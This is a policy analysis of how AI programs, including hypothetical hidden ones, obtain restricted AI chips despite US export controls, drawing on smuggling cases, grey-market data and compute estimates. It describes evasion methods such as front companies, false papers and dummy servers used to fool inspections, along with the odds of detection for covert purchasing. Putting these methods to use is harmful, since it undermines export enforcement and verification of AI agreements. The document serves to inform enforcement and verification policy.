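# Acquiring AI chips and keeping them running without legitimate imports

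## What does a hidden AI program need, and what is it barred from buying?

Companies train large AI models on specialised processors that only a handful of firms design and even fewer can manufacture. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since 2022 the United States has used this bottleneck to limit which countries can get the processors. Its export controls require a licence to send certain chips, tools or services to certain buyers. Researchers have also proposed using the same bottleneck to enforce a future international agreement on AI. Neither approach works if a program can collect enough chips some other way and keep them running without the maker's help.

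Most of the evidence on whether a hidden AI program could get chips and keep them running without legitimate imports comes from China. Chinese companies have spent four years getting around American export rules by buying, building and renting chips. They did their AI work openly, so a program that had to keep its existence secret would share some of their difficulties and face others that they did not.

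### The hardware

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do many multiplications and additions at once, since these make up most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

A processor that fast sits idle unless data reach it quickly. Manufacturers therefore mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor in the same package. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read roughly 3,350 gigabytes from it each second. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's supply.

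A typical server holds eight accelerators together with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. A cluster is a large number of servers wired together to work on one job. Engineers call the links that carry data between accelerators, both inside a server and across the cluster, the interconnect, and it matters as much as the chips. Inside an H100 server, each accelerator can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. Between servers, the usual figure is closer to 50 gigabytes a second.

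Training a model means repeatedly running text or other data through it, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that make up the model). One chip cannot do this for a large model, mainly because it would take too long. A single H100 would need more than 20,000 years for a run of the size calculated below. It also has too little memory. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the HBM of 25 H100s, and training needs more memory for intermediate results.

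So engineers divide the model and the data among thousands of accelerators. After each step the accelerators must pool their corrections before the next can begin, so a slow link or a single failed chip can hold up all the rest. Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese technology institute, says in the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* that thousands or tens of thousands of chips "must work together reliably for months". The Global Times is Chinese state media and the article is a polemic against American policy, but this point is undisputed. Using a finished model is less demanding, because one server or a few can answer a request without communicating with the rest of the cluster.

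### How much computing a training run takes

Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese accelerator of 2025, peaks at around 0.8 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits and so counts as roughly 0.8 H100e. Newer chips gain more speed at 8 or 4 bits than at 16, so two analysts can get quite different totals for the same warehouse of chips if they choose different arithmetic precisions. The unit also leaves out memory and interconnect.

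The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that turns into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for other chips, and while the run restarts after faults. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation.

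That is close to the largest training runs with published estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, around 2 × 10^25. Most developers no longer disclose the figure, so such estimates are inferred from cluster sizes and dates. Runs in 2026 may well have been larger. Meta did disclose that it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

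Because the formula multiplies the number of chips by running time, a program can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. Ten thousand H100s would also reach 2.7 × 10^26 operations, but in 900 days instead of 90. That is probably too slow for a program racing against open competitors, which would have moved on by then. It might be acceptable to a program that expects its competitors to have stopped because they are keeping to an agreement.

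A program also needs computing power for more than the final training run. Researchers first try out designs at smaller scale, and many of these trials fail. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went to research and development, and that the final training runs of released models made up a minority of that research and development spending. Running thousands of copies of the finished model to do research or write software would also require accelerators for as long as the work went on.

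### What the United States controls

The United States has several times changed the measure it uses to decide whether a chip is too capable to export, and these changes explain most of the odd products that Chinese firms have ended up with.

The series began in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports. It covered accelerators, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking equipment. An accelerator was controlled only if it met two thresholds. The first was an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, totaled over all connections to other chips except memory, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The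 second was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, and the company responded with the H800, an H100 with its links slowed to below the first threshold.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect test, so the H800 no longer escaped the controls. It kept the arithmetic scale, renamed total processing performance (TPP). An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. A second test covered smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP per square millimetre was high enough, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. The rule also covered Chinese companies outside China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it barred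 exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but did not expressly specify whether renting out the computing counted.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. It was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which matters most when a finished model answers requests. In April 2025 Washington closed this gap too, telling Nvidia that the H20 and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth now needed a licence. Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

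In December 2024 the Biden administration also gave separately sold HBM its own entry in the export control list. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the FDD, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, the Commerce Department acknowledged a year later that the suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end components without a licence.

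The largest loosening came in January 2026, a month after President Trump announced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally get. Exporters must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, keep shipments to China and Macau to no more than 50% of those to American customers, and have an independent laboratory in the United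 States test the goods. Tang and Tran report that, by some estimates, the cap would still allow just under a million H200s.

It is less clear how many chips were actually shipped. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, out of requests for over 3.4 million, according to documents released by a House committee. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* gives these figures, citing the New York Times. FDD notes that in July the head of the Bureau told Congress there had been "very few shipments" against the licences granted. Beijing was meanwhile restricting imports to protect its own chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to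 enter the mainland, and puts Nvidia's sales of licensed chips of that generation to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October. That works out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so either most of the chips had yet to appear in Nvidia's accounts or the count is wrong. In any case, approvals are a poor guide to the amount of working hardware.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. The halt may not last. Nvidia announced it while its co-founder Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, was out of his post as chief executive, and Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* reports that he has since returned. The government has also not withdrawn the January policy. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions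 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

The newest rule took effect two days after Nvidia's announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese firms. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion (the movement of chips out of a lawful supply chain to a buyer barred from having them). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for the rental control as 12 million TPP, added up across linked sites. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation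 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the formula above, 750 H100s yield about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a hundredth of the total in the worked example.

As of early December 2026, a Chinese firm may receive an H200 if both governments permit it and Nvidia is willing to ship it. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips above the January limits. Nvidia asked for permission to sell its next generation, Blackwell, but the administration never granted it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The chip restrictions apply to 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

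### Barred buyers and hidden programs

A barred buyer is a firm or state that may not legally import advanced chips but does not need to hide its AI work. Chinese AI companies are the standard case. A hidden program is an AI project that must stay secret from those who would stop it, for example because it breaks an international agreement. A project can be either or both. A company in a country that American rules don't restrict can order H200s today without a licence, but if it were running a hidden program, the record of that order could expose it.

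Both need thousands of accelerators, the HBM inside them, and links fast enough to make them work as one machine, all of which come from very few suppliers. Secrecy does not reduce the computation that training requires. Both are also likely to run hardware whose maker has no obligation to provide repairs, spare parts or software updates, at least for whatever they obtain outside lawful channels.

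Concealment adds a second set of constraints, which apply even to chips that a program could buy lawfully. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 application must describe the customer's physical security, explain how the customer screens the people who use the chips, and list remote users from China and other restricted countries. Alibaba could complete this application routinely, but a hidden program could not do so truthfully and stay hidden. A barred buyer can also put up a large building with its own substation, advertise for engineers, publish its results and ask its government for help. A hidden program has to disguise each of those or do without. A barred buyer can get more computing power by paying for more chips, but for a hidden program each additional chip also raises the chance of discovery. This creates a covert compute ceiling, the largest amount of working computing power a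 hidden program could hold without anyone discovering it.

A hidden program also has some advantages. It has no public customers, so it can spend its chips on training and research. If a government runs it, customs officers, grid operators and chip factories can all help hide it, so it only has to deceive foreign intelligence services and inspectors. And a program that saw an agreement coming could buy chips openly beforehand. My best guess is therefore that the Chinese figures are a generous estimate of what a hidden program could collect once the rules are in force, but I have no good basis for saying how generous.

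A buyer can get around a bar on importing AI chips in six known ways. It can smuggle chips across a border in breach of export rules. It can use a front company, which buys chips in its own name for a concealed end user. It can stockpile as many chips as possible before a restriction takes effect. It can have chips made at home, if factories there can produce enough working ones. It can buy the weaker chips that remain legal and use more of them. It can also rent computing from a data centre abroad without importing any chips.

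These routes can partly replace one another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on rented computing would push some firms back towards buying hardware, and so towards grey markets and smuggling, while easier access to H200s would reduce demand for renting. A figure for one route from a year when the others were open may therefore understate how much that route could supply if the others closed.

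## How do restricted chips reach buyers who may not import them?

An accelerator usually passes through several companies before it reaches its user. Nvidia designs it, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a server builder such as Supermicro or Dell installs it in a machine. Large customers often buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, while smaller ones go through distributors and resellers. A freight company then delivers the machine to the address on the order.

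Most of the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered began with a sale that looked lawful. The buyer on paper was typically in Malaysia, Singapore or a neighbouring country, where American rules did not then require a licence, and the hardware went on to China. The November 2026 rule closed that gap for several of these countries, but the cases below all began before it.

Grunewald and Aird (2023), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, anticipated this pattern. *AI chip smuggling into China* described two ways to smuggle at scale. In one, shell companies in several countries each place small orders with distributors. In the other, a few working cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder, serving some real customers, and sending a large part of the hardware to China. Bulk buying yields more chips per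 front, but the seller vets the buyer more strictly. Grunewald and Aird guessed that Chinese buyers who seriously tried could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000. A single case now before a New York court may have involved some 80,000 chips over two years.

### Front companies that buy in bulk

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server builder Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then had a logistics firm repack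 them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

The front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, about 5% of Supermicro's revenue over the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors valued only part of what reached China, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, they state in the indictment only that most of the company's orders went to China. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, but that figure covers all the company's purchases.

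Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought roughly 16,000 chips, about as many as Meta's Llama 3 cluster held. The scheme allegedly moved these chips in about three weeks.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. No trial has yet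 tested the dollar figures.

The evidence that restricted chips reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is indirect. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or with another lawful buyer when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI's range for the number that reached China therefore starts at zero.

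Megaspeed looks like the cloud front that Grunewald and Aird described. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to the filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). But its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, so it had real business. American rules at the time generally allowed a cloud company abroad to rent computing to Chinese customers, so links to Chinese clients would not show that Megaspeed had shipped them chips.

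Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, it said that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. The American government has not endorsed that account. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed an investigation that began in 2024 and is now a criminal inquiry, but disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law. The Trump administration has since blacklisted Megaspeed, according to Head Topics. Blacklisting is an administrative measure and does not require a conviction.

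### False papers and smaller shipments

Courts have established more about a much smaller case, in which Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Epoch AI reports that the plea agreement indicates 1,776 H100s reached China. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu shipped chips to Singapore in November 2024 under papers describing them as computer servers, and that they went on to Hong Kong without the required licence.

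The methods prosecutors alleged also included false certificates promising that the chips would stay in the United States, vacant offices used as business addresses, and payments to Hao Global that passed through several countries (Click2Houston, *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*, 2025). In December 2025, two other men were in custody on related charges that had not been proven.

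In the newest large case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. They accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. These claims are also unproven.

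Lui's company allegedly ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur, according to his indictment. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine.

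### The market inside China

Chips that cross the border often go to grey-market dealers, who trade outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. Selling the chips breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips.

The Financial Times reported the largest sales, finding that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia hardware in China between April and July 2025, during the H20 ban. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the total to about 24,000 chips. The sales figures come from journalists, not a court. Adding them to the Supermicro total could count some servers twice, because the Financial Times often saw Supermicro machines on sale, along with others from Dell and Asus.

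Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the ban ended, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI does not know whether grey-market sales recovered.

In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined official records of Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. A state institute under the industry ministry, for example, bought four A100s, the model that preceded the H100. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised.

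Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, so these contracts do not account for the large volumes. They also do not show how each chip entered China. An A100 sold in 2025 could have arrived lawfully before the October 2022 controls and been resold since. The contracts are better evidence that Chinese buyers feel little need to hide their purchases, since public institutions name restricted chips in government documents.

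### What the buyer loses

The most visible cost is the resale price, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times what the server builder charges. Three 2024 deals in its case records allow a rough check of that range. Each price in the table is the cost of the servers divided by the number of chips.

| Reported deal | Chips | Builder's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
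| $103 million | about 2,000 | about $25,000 | about $51,500 | about 106% |
| $230 million | 4,800 | $37,500 | about $47,900 | about 28% |
| $120 million | 2,400 | not given | $50,000 | unknown |

The resale prices are all around $50,000, and most of the variation in the markup comes from what analysts assume the original seller charged. A price of $50,000 is about 43% above the $35,000 in the Lui order. Grunewald and Aird had expected buyers to get only 20% less computing power per dollar through small shell companies and 3% less through large cloud fronts. They assumed that smugglers would only cover their costs, though they warned that sellers might charge far more.

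Delay has probably mattered less to buyers than price. According to the Supermicro indictment, diversions of the B200 began in April 2025, only months after Nvidia started shipping Blackwell chips in volume, and by mid-2025 the Financial Times described the B200 as widely available in China. However, a buyer who depends on one front company can suddenly lose its supply if the manufacturer or the Commerce Department stops the shipments.

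Lot size is a bigger problem for anyone building a large cluster. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 processors and loose card listings about 400, although CNAS considers these numbers patchy and probably unreliable. One vendor told the New York Times that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 per order, a 10,000-chip cluster would take 40 orders.

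Those orders might contain different chips. An A100 does 16-bit arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so in a shared training job the H100s would sit idle while the A100s caught up, unless engineers gave the A100s less of the work. Buying in bulk through a front company avoids most of this problem because the server builder supplies identical machines.

Some buyers also lose the goods altogether. In the Hao Global investigation, agents seized more than $50 million of processors. At $35,000 each, that is about 1,400 chips, compared with the 1,776 that got through. The US attorney in Houston said that agents had kept about $100 million of chips from going overseas, according to KEDT (2025). The Justice Department did not mention recovering any servers when it announced the Supermicro case. Fraud against buyers is harder to measure because they have little reason to complain in public.

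Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues smuggled servers soon lose their value because they receive no official support or software updates. But Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, and buyers who pay $50,000 per chip evidently expect the hardware to last for some time.

### What enforcement can do, and where it has failed

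The main tool after a sale is the end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer to confirm that the hardware is at the location listed in the paperwork. The Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared for such visits by filling the front company's warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. They used the dummies for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Prosecutors say the real servers had long since gone to China by the time of the inspection and that Sun lied to the officials, according to *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Sun pleaded guilty to counts including obstruction of justice.

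Agents arrested Liaw and Sun three months after the deception, but this did little to recover the hardware. The arrests came nearly two and a half years after October 2023, when prosecutors say the scheme began. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested him in late 2026.

Refusing to sell is quicker, but it works only if every seller refuses. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. But trade records cited by the New York Times show that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought Nvidia-based equipment until February 2026, with purchases of at least $4.8 billion since June 2024. Either other suppliers kept selling to it or earlier orders were still arriving.

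American officials also need help from the countries the chips pass through. Singapore joined the end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but its government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does act when someone breaks Singaporean law. In 2025, its police arrested three men over servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors charged them with fraud.

Limited funding also hinders enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year for all export enforcement. The White House asked Congress to raise the Bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS recommended that the Bureau track who owns controlled chips abroad, as did Grunewald and Aird, so that inspectors would at least know which chips should be in a warehouse.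 CNAS also proposed adding location checks to the chips.

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, and that monetary penalties across all export control cases were 18 times those under President Biden. The Supermicro defendants face up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count, and Lui faces up to 50 years in total. These penalties threaten brokers, executives and anyone who travels to the United States, but they have little effect on a buyer in Beijing who already has the servers.

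### When the buyer must also stay secret

The Chinese buyers in these cases hid from American officials and manufacturers' compliance staff, but did not hide much from their own suppliers. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants discussed with brokers exactly where in China the servers should go. Dealers showed their stock to reporters, and universities published their contracts. A hidden program could not accept any of this exposure, so it would need more layers of intermediaries, each of which would add a fee and more people who knew something.

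The extra fees would probably matter least. Ten thousand H100s cost about $500 million at the grey-market price, and a government could afford even twice that. Secrecy would be a bigger problem, because investigations that fail to stop chips often trace them later. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, since catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier deals. If prosecutors reconstruct a shipment two years later, a barred buyer loses nothing because the chips are already running, but the indictment could end a hidden program.

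The risk of discovery grows with each separate purchase. Epoch AI's central guess, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators or journalists uncover a quarter of diverted computing power. If a program buys in five lots, each with an independent one-in-four chance of being uncovered, the chance that all five stay secret is 0.75^5, or about 24%. With ten lots it is under 6%. Epoch AI's range is wide, however, and if each lot has only a one-in-ten chance of being uncovered, the chance that all five stay secret is 59%.

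Fewer, larger orders would help with that sum but attract attention in other ways. One broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia insisted on sending staff to check the installation. Megaspeed's purchases drew the interest of intelligence agencies as well as customs investigators. American officials suspected a former executive of spying for China, but investigators have not established this and Beijing denies it.

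Tracing a shipment does not always identify the final user. The Justice Department named no Chinese customers when it announced the Supermicro charges, so layers of brokers may protect the buyer even after a scheme is exposed. That protection would be weaker under an international agreement on AI, because inspectors who learned that 10,000 chips had gone missing in a country would have a reason to search it even if they did not know who had bought them.

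People inside the supply chain could also expose a hidden program. Patel notes that a guilty plea like Sun's tends to produce cooperating witnesses, and CNAS wants Congress to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. The program's operators would have to worry about everyone who could profit from reporting it, including brokers who didn't know what the chips were for but knew the order was unusual.

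Despite these risks, China's open grey market would help a hidden program avoid notice today. The market has dozens of dealers and many ordinary customers, so an order for a few hundred chips would not stand out, and the program could pass for another startup avoiding American rules. If China joined an agreement and enforced it at home, dealers would stop advertising, and the remaining buyers would be much easier to spot.

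## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many restricted accelerators have reached China, because court cases and press reports cover only part of the traffic. In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate, which is about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

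### Two places to count

Analysts can estimate the number of smuggled chips either where they leave the lawful supply chain or where they reach buyers in China. For the first, they add up the chips that front companies allegedly diverted, then adjust for false allegations and undiscovered cases. For the second, they multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then add an estimate for buyers who import without a dealer. Epoch AI used both methods for 2024 and 2025, reasoning that the totals should roughly agree because every smuggled chip passes through both points.

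Both calculations multiply several uncertain numbers. Epoch AI therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each number from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the total that half of the runs exceed.

### From alleged cases to a total

The export-end calculation starts with twelve alleged cases, which total about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI converts these to roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at 8-bit precision, counting an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000. Together they make up nearly 90% of the alleged total, and neither has been tested at trial.

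Epoch AI then adjusts the alleged total downward. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that Megaspeed sent between zero and 50,000 chips. It also multiplies the total by an accuracy factor, with a median of 80%, because reports can be wrong. The middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everything else, and 80% of that sum is about 153,000. So slightly more than half of the alleged computing power probably reached China.

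The last step matters most. Epoch AI scales up the known cases using its guess that only a quarter of the diverted computing power has come to light. With round numbers, the sum is:

282,000 H100e × 0.5 (share that arrived) ÷ 0.25 (share detected) = 564,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000. Changing only the share detected gives these totals:

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total |
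|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 H100e |
| 25% | 564,000 H100e |
| 60% | 235,000 H100e |
| 80% | 176,000 H100e |

The totals at 10% and 80% almost match the simulation's 90% interval for the export end, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from a single number that nobody has measured. The rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) behind Epoch AI's guess are only a loose guide, because American officials cannot thoroughly audit a sample of Chinese data centres the way tax authorities audit a sample of returns to see what their ordinary checks missed.

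Epoch AI also gives the range inconsistently, as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with almost the same median. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, where it raises the simple total from 176,000 to 235,000.

Evidence since April makes large-scale smuggling look more likely in one of the two largest cases and less likely in the other. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the Supermicro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. That makes it more likely most of the servers went to China. Nvidia now says it visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many were there. But two of the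 eight data-centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Megaspeed sent nothing to China, the central estimate falls by about 180,000 H100e.

A newly discovered case doesn't necessarily raise the estimated total, because it raises the share of smuggled chips that has been detected. Grunewald also relays a report, based on two people who know a former Megaspeed executive, that she helped move about 240,000 banned chips worth $7.5 billion into China. If that is true and none of these chips are already on Epoch AI's list, known arrivals rise from about 140,000 H100e to 380,000. If known arrivals are still a quarter of the total, the total is 1.5 million. But it could still be 564,000, with two-thirds now detected instead of a quarter.

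### From dealers to a total

Epoch AI took most of its numbers for the Chinese end from the CNAS paper of June 2025. CNAS assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers were selling restricted chips in 2024, and that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month, which gives 117,000 chips a year. CNAS's published median is 140,000 chips, partly because it also allowed a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were shipping in bulk. Its 90% interval runs from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

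Sales per dealer are the weak point of CNAS's estimate. Its tally of press reports implies that the average dealer sells about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of its range. Seventy dealers selling at that rate would move only 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate. CNAS assumed higher sales because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few dealers of that size would outsell all the small ones, though it accepts that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. The number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 therefore depends heavily on how many big dealers there were, which the press reports don't establish.

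In October 2023, the same two researchers estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later median estimate was eleven times as high.

Epoch AI kept the CNAS ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, and it allowed for much larger sales during the H20 ban to account for a dealer as big as Gate of the Era. It then assumed that dealers and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scaled up to cover the rest. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

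Epoch AI combined the estimates from the two ends by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on the export end because indictments there give specific quantities. Averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median, which is why the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000. It also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors at the two ends are independent. They may not be, since both estimates rely on some of the same press reports. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too strong, since its export-end estimate alone gives a 5% chance of fewer than 180,000.

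### Why the published estimates differ

The third main estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It took the CNAS median for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and ran its own simulation for 2025. The total for the two years was 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. News of the Supermicro case alone had raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

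| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100e | 2025, chips | 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI recalculates it | 136,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

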